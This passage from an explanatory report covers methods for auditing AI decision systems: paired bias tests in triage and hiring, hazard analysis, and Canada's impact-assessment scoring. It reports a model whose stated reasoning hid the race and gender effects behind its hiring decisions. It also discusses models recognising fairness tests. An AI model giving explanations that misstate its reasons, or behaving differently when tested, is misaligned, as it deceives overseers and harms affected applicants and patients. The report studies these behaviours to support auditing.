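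Pairing reduces the number of cases needed. If the two decisions differ in 6% of pairs, about 1,200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2 percentage points. A test that compares two separate groups of applicants, about half of whom get a yes, would need nearly 10,000 in each.

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, so assessors should also report the flip rate, (b + c) / n, which is the share of pairs with different decisions. This rate is meaningful only when compared with the result of step 5. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran the same 352 cases five times through each of ten models. Most models gave the same answers every time, but one did so in only 3.7% of cases, and the researchers excluded it.

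Step 6 guards against mistaking an unresponsive system for a fair one, since a system that responds to nothing will show no bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that when Nemotron-3-Ultra answered yes or no, removing two required qualifications did not lower its shortlisting rate for any of 14 jobs. When the model gave a numerical score, the same change lowered the average score for 13 of them. A deployer that plans to use yes-or-no answers should therefore test scores as well.

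### Emergency triage

Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested signals less direct than a name. The study used 32 "proxy variables" that were not supposed to affect a patient's urgency, including insurance, neighbourhood income and time of arrival. Each variable had a positive and a negative sentence. For insurance, the positive sentence described a patient with comprehensive private cover, and the negative one described an uninsured patient who had delayed care because of the cost.

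Zhang added these sentences, one at a time, to 220 patient records from a Boston hospital. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, then rated each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 that most US emergency departments use.

For three-quarters of the 32 variables, the average rating differed significantly between the positive and negative sentences. Chance alone would produce one or two such differences. For some variables, both sentences moved the rating in the same direction, which suggests the model responded more to the topic than to what the sentence said about it.

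The model also rated patients as more urgent if they arrived by ambulance. White patients at this hospital were more likely to arrive by ambulance than equally urgent Black patients, so the model could put white patients first without using race.

The study tested only one model. Some of the sentences also contain information that a nurse might reasonably use, such as that the patient left hospital within the past two weeks or fears a partner after recent domestic conflict, so a change in the rating after such a sentence isn't necessarily bias.

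Aljohani and colleagues dealt with this problem in their test on children's cases by separating two kinds of added information. They counted a change as potential bias if it followed the addition of a detail such as race, language or insurance, but left clinicians to interpret changes that followed the addition of an ambulance arrival or a recent hospital stay.

The results also show why assessors should compare the two altered versions of a case with each other, not just with the original. Adding that a patient needed an interpreter changed 26% of the ratings by Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, while adding that the patient spoke English changed 19%. The two notes differed more in the direction of the changes than in how many ratings they changed. The interpreter note made 17% of ratings more urgent, compared with 5% for the note about English.

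Using a larger or medical model doesn't guarantee steadier ratings. Across all the added details, Qwen2.5-7B changed its rating 16% of the time, while MedGemma-27B-IT, a larger model trained on medical material, changed its rating 41% of the time. Further training on triage cases reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate to 5%.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) report the largest of these triage tests on gender. They swapped the gender and first name in 9,346 adult cases and ran the original and swapped versions through five models. In a further test, they removed name, age and gender from both versions.

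| Model | Ratings that changed with gender and name | Less urgent for the woman, per case less urgent for the man | Ratings that changed with name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

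Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because each changed more than 5% of its ratings. The last column gives reason to doubt this, since ratings still changed after name, age and gender were removed. The two versions should then be practically identical, so most of these remaining changes are probably random. By that measure, gender explains nearly all of Gemini's changes but perhaps few of Nemotron's, whose ratings are too unstable for triage.

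The evidence against DeepSeek is that when its ratings changed, it rated the woman as less urgent more than twice as often as it did the man, whereas random variation should affect women and men equally. Yet DeepSeek passed a group check similar to calibration, because women and men with the same rating had similar rates of hospital admission.

Telling the models to ignore demographics did not reliably help. DeepSeek's ratio fell only from 2.15 to 2.12, and the share of changed ratings rose to 34% for Mistral and 38% for GPT-4.1-Nano.

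### Hiring studies that disagree

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, of which only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured white names. Of the models released in 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the other direction. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five older models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

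The two results are compatible, because a system could invite more women to interview and still suggest lower pay for them. Keita and colleagues also varied the descriptions, using words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

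Adding realistic context to a prompt can also change the measured bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias when they used simple hiring prompts that told models not to discriminate. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small 24B, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

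Asking these last three models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the instructions limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. This test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that limit. The researchers also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender. Its stated reasoning never mentioned either, so a recruiter who read the explanations would not have noticed the bias.

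The wording of a job advertisement can determine which group a model favours. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), some models favoured non-white candidates when an advertisement used inclusive language, and some penalised them when it stressed cultural fit. An employer that tests a model with one advertisement therefore can't assume the result holds for others.

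Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear bias. They sent 40,726 requests, mostly about hiring, lending and triage, to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, they could rule out a rating advantage for Black names of more than about 0.08 points on a five-point scale.

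This result is reassuring about how these models behave when given short, plain instructions. But the researchers used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision and didn't add the company details that produced gaps in the earlier study. They also found that being listed first raised a candidate 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect at least comparable to any demographic one. Deployers that use rankings should therefore shuffle the candidates before the model ranks them.

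In one of the researchers' own checks, rewording the instructions appeared to lower the ratings of Black candidates by 0.32 points compared with white ones. This happened because a design mistake had put Black names on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

### What a name signals

A name suggests age, class and nationality as well as race, so a gap in results between two sets of names may have several causes. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of the profiles that Vohra and Ravikiran used, acknowledges that names used to signal race also signal social and economic status.

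Tests that signal a user's race in different ways can reach different conclusions about bias. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) measured how three models' answers changed when a name, dialect, earlier conversation or direct statement indicated the user's race. It used 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. The same type of signal changed the answers in almost the same way for Black and white users (a correlation of 0.98), but for users of the same race, the changes from different types of signal had a correlation of only 0.66. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals suggested an advantage for Black users and others a disadvantage.

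Names can signal class as well as race, so a deployer should test several signals of race and report exactly what it changed. A gap in results between names matters even if class explains part of it, because real applicants have those names. Removing the names may not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates who listed a historically Black college over those who listed a comparable, mostly white one.

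### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Language models may answer differently if the input looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under names suggesting different races. The models ranked all four candidates equally every time. When later asked in an open-ended question what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But the models also ranked the copies equally when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the equal rankings are little evidence of how the models treat race.

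Models appear much less likely to recognize a fairness test when each request contains only one application. No model identified such a request as a fairness test unprompted, and only 2% of answers did so when the four applications differed in quality as well as demographics. Multiple-choice questions produced much higher rates, but models answering them also labelled 74% of comparisons with no demographic difference as fairness tests. A deployer can reduce the risk of recognition by using its own cases and putting the two versions of each case in separate requests.

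### Equal treatment and good judgment

A paired test does not measure construct validity, which here means whether the score reflects ability to do the job or need for care. A system that picks candidates at random would pass the test on average, and so would one that consistently rewards long résumés, whoever wrote them.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, propose an additional test in which the right answer is known. They start with a résumé that meets a job's requirements, then remove some required qualifications or add some preferred ones. The first measure is

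criterion validity = pairs in which the model picks the better-qualified candidate / all unequal pairs.

The second measure is the share of equally qualified pairs in which the model declines to choose. When one candidate was better qualified, Claude Sonnet 4 picked that candidate in 96% of pairs, but many of the nine models scored below 95%. Models also often chose between equally qualified candidates when they should have declined.

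Castleman and colleagues describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient. It shows that the model can compare a résumé with a list of requirements, but the requirements may predict job performance poorly. An employer could check the scores the model gives applicants against their later performance, but only for the people it hired, which is the selective labels problem again.

A triage model can treat groups of patients equally and still make dangerous errors. In the study by Young and Matthews, nurses had given the most urgent rating to 16.8% of patients, but Gemini-3-Flash gave it to only 1.6%. The model placed 78% of the most urgent patients one level too low. Treating women and men identically would not correct this error. Nurses' ratings are an imperfect standard, but a hospital would need a very good reason to accept a difference this large.

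### What to ask the provider, and when to test again

Providers can change a model after the deployer has tested it. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models from five providers decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year after the first test in September 2025, two of the four models in that test had been retired, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

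The replacement models also favoured elite universities, but by different amounts. In one case, the preference now affected the decision to invest instead of the size of the investment. An investor who knew that the old model was biased would have known what to look for in the new one, but not how large the effect would be.

Facchini distinguishes replacing a model from changing how the provider runs it, for example through new safety filters or default settings. The second kind of change can happen without a new name. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, in documents they can edit, and missed the notice period in both cases that Facchini could check. Before signing a contract, a deployer can ask:

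- Does every response identify the exact model version, and can we keep using that version?
- Which changes can you make without changing the name?
- How much notice will you give, and will you put it in the contract?
- Which tasks, groups and signals have you tested, and may we see the results?
- What can you tell us about the training data, and about any later training meant to change how the model treats different groups?

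The answers to the last two questions can help a deployer design its tests but can't replace them, because the provider hasn't tested the deployer's instructions on the deployer's own cases.

The deployer should keep its set of test pairs and run it on any new version of the model before switching. It should also repeat the checks for random variation and qualifications, since the new version may be less stable or respond differently to qualifications. The deployer should run the same tests when it changes its own instructions, answer format or standard job advertisement. Because some changes to the model come without notice, it should also test a smaller set of pairs at regular intervals. An organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own computers avoids unannounced changes because it decides when to replace the model.

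## Foreseeing harms that the data do not show

Paired tests and error rates measure what a system outputs, but not what happens to people afterwards. Suppose the benefit agency's model wrongly flags a woman who has recently moved. The agency suspends her payment and posts the notice to her old address, so she finds out after the appeal deadline. The agency's database shows a suspension and no appeal, just as it would if she had committed fraud. A neighbour who hears the story and decides not to claim doesn't appear in the database. The database also doesn't show an investigator's habit of agreeing with the score, unless somebody recorded what the investigator thought before seeing the score.

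To find such harms before release, assessors must work out how the system will operate in practice or ask people who will have to deal with it. Safety engineers have structured methods for working out how a system will operate, and two have attracted the most interest for machine learning.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) dates from military engineering in the 1940s. The analyst breaks a process into steps and asks how each one could go wrong. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, set out the procedure:

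1. List everything the system or process has to do.
2. List the ways each step can fail. It may not happen, happen only partly, go too far or have an unintended effect.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and rate its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and rate its likelihood from 1 to 10.
5. Work out how anyone would notice the failure, and rate detection from 1 (very likely to notice) to 10 (very unlikely).
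6. Multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number, and use it to decide which failures to deal with first.

The benefit agency's analysis might include these four failures, with invented ratings.

| Step | Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the claim | The software is down for a day | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Review the flag | The investigator suspends the payment without opening the file | 8 | 5 | 6 | 240 |
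| Notify the claimant | The letter goes to an old address and the claimant misses the appeal deadline | 8 | 4 | 9 | 288 |
| Hear the appeal | The appeal takes four months and the claimant loses her home | 10 | 3 | 3 | 90 |

The lost letter ranks first, mainly because nobody at the agency would notice it. But the ratings are guesses, and multiplying them can push a very severe harm down the list, as with losing a home, which ranks third here. An agency would do well to examine every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its priority number.

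The direction of the detection scale also matters. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe it the other way round, with 10 for the failures people are most likely to detect. If one analyst used that scale by mistake, the lost letter would get a 2 for detection and a priority of 64, and drop from the top of the table to the bottom.

### System-theoretic process analysis

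System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) builds on a theory of accidents that the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. In this theory, safety depends on how people and machines interact, so a system can cause harm even if every part works as intended. An analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Name the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards, or dangerous conditions, that could lead to them. Decide which part of the system the organisation can control.
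2. Draw a diagram of who controls what. A controller can be a person, a team or a piece of software. It acts on something and gets feedback about the result.
3. Ask how each action could be unsafe. Somebody might take it when they shouldn't, fail to take it when they should, get the timing wrong, or continue it for too long or stop too soon.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action, such as missing feedback or a controller's mistaken idea of the situation.

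For the benefit agency, one loss is an eligible person going without money, and one hazard is a payment staying suspended without good reason. Investigators control payments, managers control investigators by setting targets, an appeals panel can overturn decisions, and developers control the model. The analyst then examines the decisions to suspend and restore payments.

| Type of unsafe action | Example | Possible cause |
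|---|---|---|
| Taken when it should not be | An investigator suspends a payment because of the score alone | The investigator thinks a high score means the model has found evidence |
| Not taken when needed | Nobody restores the payment after a successful appeal | The panel informs the claimant but not the payments team |
| Taken too early | An investigator suspends a payment before the claimant can reply | Managers reward investigators for closing cases quickly |
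| Continued too long | A suspension lasts throughout a four-month appeal | Nobody has to review open suspensions |

The diagram would also show that the appeals panel never tells the developers which decisions it overturned, so those cases stay in the training data as overpayments and the next version of the model is trained on them. An analyst using FMEA could easily miss this, because reporting back to the developers isn't a step in anyone's job. The analyst would be more likely to find the lost letter, since sending it is a step.

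An analyst using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can easily miss people who never apply if the list of steps begins when a claim arrives. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) begins with losses, and the loss "an eligible person goes without money" covers people who decide not to claim. The analyst will still overlook them if the diagram includes only the agency's own staff and software.

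A diagram also has to show how much freedom staff really have. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) points out that software can advise people in one setting and effectively control them in another. For example, if managers require investigators to justify every disagreement with the score in writing, the model may end up making most of the decisions.

### What analysts have found with these methods

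In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to software that generates images from text. They interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models and held workshops with 15 artists. They then analysed how developers prepare the training data, how a company combines the model with safety filters, and how a filmmaker might use the product. Each method produced 47 entries across these three stages. The lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses, not counting the time spent collecting information.

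Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove non-English text could also remove new English words or words used by particular social groups. The product might then fail to recognise words used by artists from those groups. Only STPA revealed problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI team giving the product team its filtering requirements too late. The researchers describe their work as a proof of concept, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

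*From Silos to Systems* includes a case closer to the benefit agency's. Developers in the Netherlands are designing a model to warn clinicians that a premature baby may have sepsis. Rismani and colleagues point out that a clinician who trusts the alert too much, or misreads it, could misdiagnose the baby. Auditors who tested only the model could find its accuracy acceptable and miss this hazard. The researchers worked mainly from a published paper and a meeting with the project's technical staff. They showed that the hazard is plausible, but only a trial with clinicians could show how often it occurs. They also note that STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, which poorly fits colleagues who decide together.

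Practitioners like the structure of both methods but doubt that their employers would adopt them. For the 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who work on the ethical risks of machine learning at six companies, and gave them a five-minute introduction to each method. Participants said that FMEA doesn't prompt analysts to consider how people interact with the system, and one thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls STPA labour-intensive and proposes using language models to help with it.

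A hiring study gives some idea of how much one analyst misses. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) adapted a simpler safety method, in which analysts go through a workflow and list hazards. Two analysts separately marked up diagrams of the real hiring processes at an international machinery manufacturer and a Swiss university school, then discussed their results.

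| | Manufacturer | University school |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found by both analysts | 7 | 6 |
| Hazards found by only one analyst | 2 and 6 | 3 and 5 |
| Total | 15 | 14 |

Either analyst working alone would have missed between 2 and 6 hazards. Biologists use the overlap between two counts to estimate how many animals both counts missed, and the same formula gives a rough estimate here:

total hazards ≈ (found by the first analyst × found by the second) / found by both.

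For the manufacturer, this is 9 × 13 / 7, or about 17, so the analysts may have missed two. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the analysts' oversights are unrelated, and two people who use the same method tend to overlook the same things.

Some of the hazards concern people who would never appear in hiring data. For example, an unnecessarily demanding job description could discourage qualified people from applying. Candidates who practise with a language model could also have an advantage if the employer uses the same model to write its interview questions. Human resources staff at both organisations confirmed that the hazards were relevant. However, only three people took part, and they run the hiring processes, so somebody who decided not to apply might have named different hazards.

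### Crossing stakeholders with types of bias

Organisations can also present people with short scenarios and ask what harm they would expect. *ECHO* does this for every combination of stakeholder group and type of bias. Its developers tried it on systems for diagnosing disease and hiring, with four stakeholder groups and five types of bias for each, or 40 combinations in total.

The developers used ChatGPT-4 to suggest stakeholders and draft the scenarios, then refined the results. They recruited 251 students from two European universities, most of them in computer science, and gave them an hour's lecture on bias and harm. Each student read two scenarios and chose up to two harms for each from a list. ChatGPT-4 also answered for every scenario. They recorded each harm chosen by at least half of the respondents, or the most common choices if none reached half.

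The table shows the results for disease diagnosis. "Health" is short for the category "diminished health and well-being".

| Type of bias | Patient | Marginalised patient groups | Developer | Healthcare institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups missing from the data | Health 60%, lost opportunity 53% | Stereotyping 67% | Health 67% | Health 50% |
| Poor proxies | Health 63% | Stereotyping 79%, denial of self-identity 63% | Health 56% | Health 53% |
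| Model too simple | Health 80% | Stereotyping 67% | Lost service or benefit 53% | Health 68% |
| Unrepresentative test data | Health 56%, lost opportunity 56%, lost service or benefit 50% | Alienation 44% | Extra work 53% | Health 61% |
| Use outside the intended setting or role | Health 47%, alienation 42% | Stereotyping 42% | Alienation, health and loss of control, 44% each | Extra work 50% |

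In hiring, respondents most often expected applicants to lose opportunities, and 72% chose this harm when the test data were unrepresentative. For marginalised groups of applicants, they often chose demeaning treatment or stereotyping. When a hiring system operated outside its intended role, 56% expected its developers to lose control.

These results show what students expect, and many of them are unsurprising. The type of bias clearly affected the answers for only one of the eight combinations of system and stakeholder, the one involving marginalised patient groups (p = 0.001). Four others met only a looser 10% threshold, which the developers chose because the study was exploratory. The percentages are also imprecise because each scenario received only about 16 responses.

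Some answers suggest that respondents found the categories confusing. A few chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence, and it is hard to say what diminished health means for a hospital. (The developers interpret it as damage to the hospital's reputation.)

A fixed list also prevents respondents from naming harms the developers didn't think of. The benefit agency could adapt the method by giving its scenarios to claimants and caseworkers and asking an open question. Some claimants might say they would stop claiming if a letter accused them of an overpayment they didn't understand.

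### Language models that suggest harms

Several tools use language models to produce ideas that a project team might miss. *RiskLens* (2026), a paper on using past incidents to evaluate risk, describes four of the tools that researchers have built:

- AHA! generates examples of how a system's failures could harm different stakeholders.
- Farsight takes the prompt that a developer is writing for an AI application, retrieves reports of related incidents, and suggests uses, stakeholders and harms that the developer can edit.
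- ExploreGen suggests possible uses of a technology and classifies their risk using the categories in the EU's AI Act.
- BLIP extracts and summarises undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles.

AHA! and ExploreGen generate possibilities, while BLIP and Farsight also draw on documented events. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) examines how to involve developers who take little interest in responsible AI work. According to the paper, such tools aim to provide realistic examples and widen the range of harms people consider.

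A short exercise can generate many ideas about possible harms. In the *Farsight* (2024) user study, 42 participants listed 895 distinct possible harms, about 21 each, for features such as an email summariser. They thought of some themselves and selected others from the Farsight tool's suggestions. Seven raters then judged likelihood and severity on four-point scales, with three raters per harm.

The raters sometimes disagreed widely. For example, the harm that a tool for rewriting emails could leak data from other people's messages received ratings of 3, 1 and 2 for likelihood and 4, 4 and 2 for severity. The total of 895 therefore measures how many harms people and software can list, and a project team would still need to decide which ones deserve attention.

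A language model also has little information about local conditions unless somebody describes them. It could suggest that claimants might miss a deadline, but it wouldn't have the information that the agency's records are often months behind when people move. The benefit agency would probably get more useful suggestions if it gave the model its workflow diagram, and caseworkers should then check the results.

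### Asking the people affected

Claimants know things about dealing with the agency that its staff and a language model may not. The toolkit in Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* offers a way to ask them. The lab opened in May 2023 and developed the toolkit during 18 months of pilots. The toolkit is for city agencies, companies and non-profit organisations that want to assess a system before using it.

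The organisation first identifies community groups that work with people the system could affect, then holds two sessions with each group. The first covers the basics of AI, so that participants can discuss the system on a more equal footing. In the second, staff describe the planned system and ask participants about their hopes, expectations and concerns. The organisation then writes a report, which the lab recommends publishing and sharing with the participants.

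Data & Society reports that such conversations produced "essential insights" into likely effects and gave organisations a chance to rethink a project. According to the toolkit, they can expose false assumptions in the design, raise questions the organisation needs to answer and suggest other ways to solve the problem. But neither the toolkit's main page nor its starter guide describes the findings of any individual pilot, so a reader can't tell which assumptions proved false or whether an agency changed its plans.

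The starter guide lists the resources required but not their prices. Each community group needs two 90-minute sessions and a fee. The organisation must also pay for participants' gift cards, interpreters, childcare and an accessible room. If the benefit agency worked with five groups, it would hold ten sessions totalling 15 hours, and would need considerably more time for outreach and preparation.

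The method does not measure how large or common an effect will be. If three of twelve participants say they would give up a claim after an accusation, the agency has learned that this can happen, but not that a quarter of claimants would do it. The people most afraid of the agency may also stay away from its meetings. Working through community groups may help, as might letting those groups run sessions without agency staff present.

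The starter guide presents these conversations as an assessment that organisations without large technical teams can manage. That makes sense for a small city agency, but the conversations can't replace tests of error rates, because claimants are unlikely to notice that a model wrongly flags disabled people 2 percentage points more often than others.

### Whether the predicted harms occur

There is very little evidence on whether any of these methods predict harms that later happen. The hazard analyses and the ECHO survey stopped before release, and the Farsight ratings are opinions about hypothetical harms. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), in which student teams completed assessment forms for imaginary video chatbots, also notes how little anyone has tested such forms.

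In the image-generation study, Rismani and colleagues compared their findings with published research and news reports. Some findings matched known problems, such as filters that fail to catch all adult content. This suggests that the methods can lead analysts to real problems, though the analysts may have already known about some of them. Other findings were new, and the study can't show whether those problems ever occurred. The researchers acknowledge that full validation is hard when the failures haven't happened yet.

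A follow-up study could calculate two figures:

- coverage = listed harms that occurred / all harms that occurred;
- hit rate = listed harms that occurred / all listed harms.

Suppose the benefit agency lists 40 harms before release. Over the next year, 10 harms come to light, 6 of which were on the list. Coverage is 60% (6 of 10) and the hit rate is 15% (6 of 40). The low hit rate isn't necessarily a fault, because a listed harm that the agency prevents counts as a wrong prediction. For example, the agency may have read about the lost letters and prevented that harm by phoning people before suspending payments. Coverage is more informative, but it can be overstated if nobody looks for harms such as people not applying.

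Researchers could get results sooner by giving analysts the original plans for an older system whose harms are now known and asking them to predict those harms. Obscure cases, or ones that came to light after the training of any language model used, would be better tests than famous ones. Most analysts have heard of robodebt, for example, and a language model has probably been trained on text about it. Comparing the results with those of a team that brainstormed for the same number of hours would show whether the structure helps.

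Without such studies, the argument for these methods is that they take little time and reveal plausible harms. Ten hours of analysis is worthwhile if it reveals that nobody restores payments after an appeal. But a long list of harms doesn't show that an assessment was thorough, and it can make the few that matter easy to miss. The agency should assign each serious harm to a named person, with a change to make or something to measure after release.

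### Who can act on the findings

Correctly predicting a harm helps only if somebody can change the project. In the 2022 interviews by Rismani and colleagues, participants said that the people who assess a system may lack the authority to act on their findings. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and it can be hard to win acceptance for recommendations that delay a launch.

Affected people usually have even less influence. A central question in Data & Society's earlier study of impact assessments is whom an assessment empowers and whom it doesn't. The lab's toolkit can be criticized on the same grounds, because an agency could follow every step, publish a report and release the system unchanged. The starter guide even suggests using the materials in a "PR emergency", when a meeting may do more to calm the public than to change the system.

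The guide recommends starting while an organisation is still defining the problem, before it has settled the budget and scope. The idea is easiest to abandon at that point, so participants have a better chance of influencing the decision. The benefit agency could give them more influence by publishing a reasoned response to each concern and by letting a body outside the project team delay release until the agency has dealt with the serious ones.

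## How impact questionnaires compute a risk level

After listing possible harms, an agency still has to decide how much scrutiny its system needs before release. Canada's federal departments do this by filling in an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The total points from their answers place the system at one of four levels, each with its own safeguards.

The figures below come from the October 2025 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version. The secretariat has also revised the scoring since 2019, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), so a cut-off can move by a point or two between versions.

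### From answers to a level

The risk questions fall into six areas. The last column shows invented results for the housing-benefit agency, as if it were a Canadian department.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Benefit agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 27 |
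| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The agency's raw score is 90 / 169, or 53%. A score of up to 25% means Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% means Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% means Level III (high), and above 75% means Level IV (very high). The agency's model is therefore Level III.

The mitigation questions can change this. They are worth up to 75 points, 10 for consulting people and 65 for measures such as audit trails, privacy safeguards and a way to appeal. The rule has a single step:

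- if the mitigation score is below 80% of the maximum, the final score equals the raw score;
- if it is 80% or more, the final score is 0.85 × the raw score.

Since 80% of 75 is 60, an agency with 60 mitigation points reduces its score from 90 to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and drops to Level II. With 59 points, it stays at 90 and Level III, as it would with no mitigation measures. The same deduction can lower any raw score from 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II, and any from 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III.

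A high bar prevents a department from lowering its score with a few easy measures, but it also gives a team with 59 points a strong reason to reconsider one of its answers. A gradual deduction would remove most of that incentive. If the deduction were 15% multiplied by the share of mitigation points earned, the agency's score would be 79.4 with 59 points and 79.2 with 60.

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before release, and publish the second result. The secretariat says that adding safeguards does not change a system's level and that only a new assessment can. But the second assessment is a new one, so a department that starts at Level III could add enough safeguards to earn the deduction, come out at Level II and no longer have to meet some of the Level III requirements.

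### Unknown answers

Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because a safeguard that nobody can confirm earns no credit. But on risk questions, it makes a system appear safer the less the department knows about it.

Suppose the benefit agency buys its model from a vendor that won't explain where the training data came from. The agency's known answers add up to 80 points, or 47%, which is Level II. Four data questions, worth up to 12 points in total, remain unanswered. The worst answers to all four would raise the score to 92 points, or 54%, which is Level III.

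The instruction is easier to defend early in a project, when many answers don't exist yet and the second assessment should supply them. But if the agency bought the product, they may still be missing then. The agency could calculate the total both ways, publish both totals, and apply the stricter level until the vendor answers.

### What each level requires

The level determines which safeguards the department must have. The table combines the peer review rules in the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* with other requirements from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

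| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human | A human |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |
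| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Some safeguards apply at every level, including bias testing before launch, monitoring and telling people how to challenge a decision. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed requiring a senior official's approval and basic training even at Level I, while still requiring humans to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

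For the benefit agency, one mitigation point therefore determines whether a person must make the final decision to stop someone's rent money. The point doesn't affect peer review, which requires at least one expert at either level.

A peer reviewer first compares the department's answers with its documents to confirm that the level is right. If the answers need correcting, the review pauses until the department resolves the discrepancies. The reviewer then examines matters such as data quality, fairness, privacy and the choice of model, but doesn't have to repeat the department's tests. The guide suggests allowing one to three months. The department must publish the report, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes live.

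The department chooses the reviewer and may pay for the review. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and leaves the department to manage it. A bigger gap is that systems at Level I are not reviewed. Wrong or missing answers can lower a system's score enough to place it at Level I, where it avoids the check most likely to expose those errors.

### What completed assessments contain

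Few completed assessments are public. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) cite a count by researchers at Western University in Ontario, who found published government assessments for only about 12 of 303 automated tools (4%). Das and colleagues also analysed the first federal AI register, which the Canadian government released in November 2025. It lists 409 systems from 42 organisations, and they found few completed assessments.

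These figures don't show that departments broke the rules in the other cases. The directive covers only systems that make or support decisions about clients, and 86% of the systems on the register are for the government's own staff. Many are translation tools, chatbots or aids to legal research. Calculating a compliance rate would require knowing how many of the systems the directive covers.

The register is a poor guide to that. About a quarter of the entries omit what data the system uses. One entry covers a border agency tool that draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods, but has almost no information on what officers do with a flag. Chinook, a tool that summarises visa applications for immigration officers, isn't listed under that name. The immigration department maintains that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel and is not AI.

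The assessments that departments publish can contain little detail. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined one for a tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. It found little discussion of why the tool might cause harm. It also found a series of yes-or-no questions, including whether the stakes of the decision are very high, with no room to elaborate.

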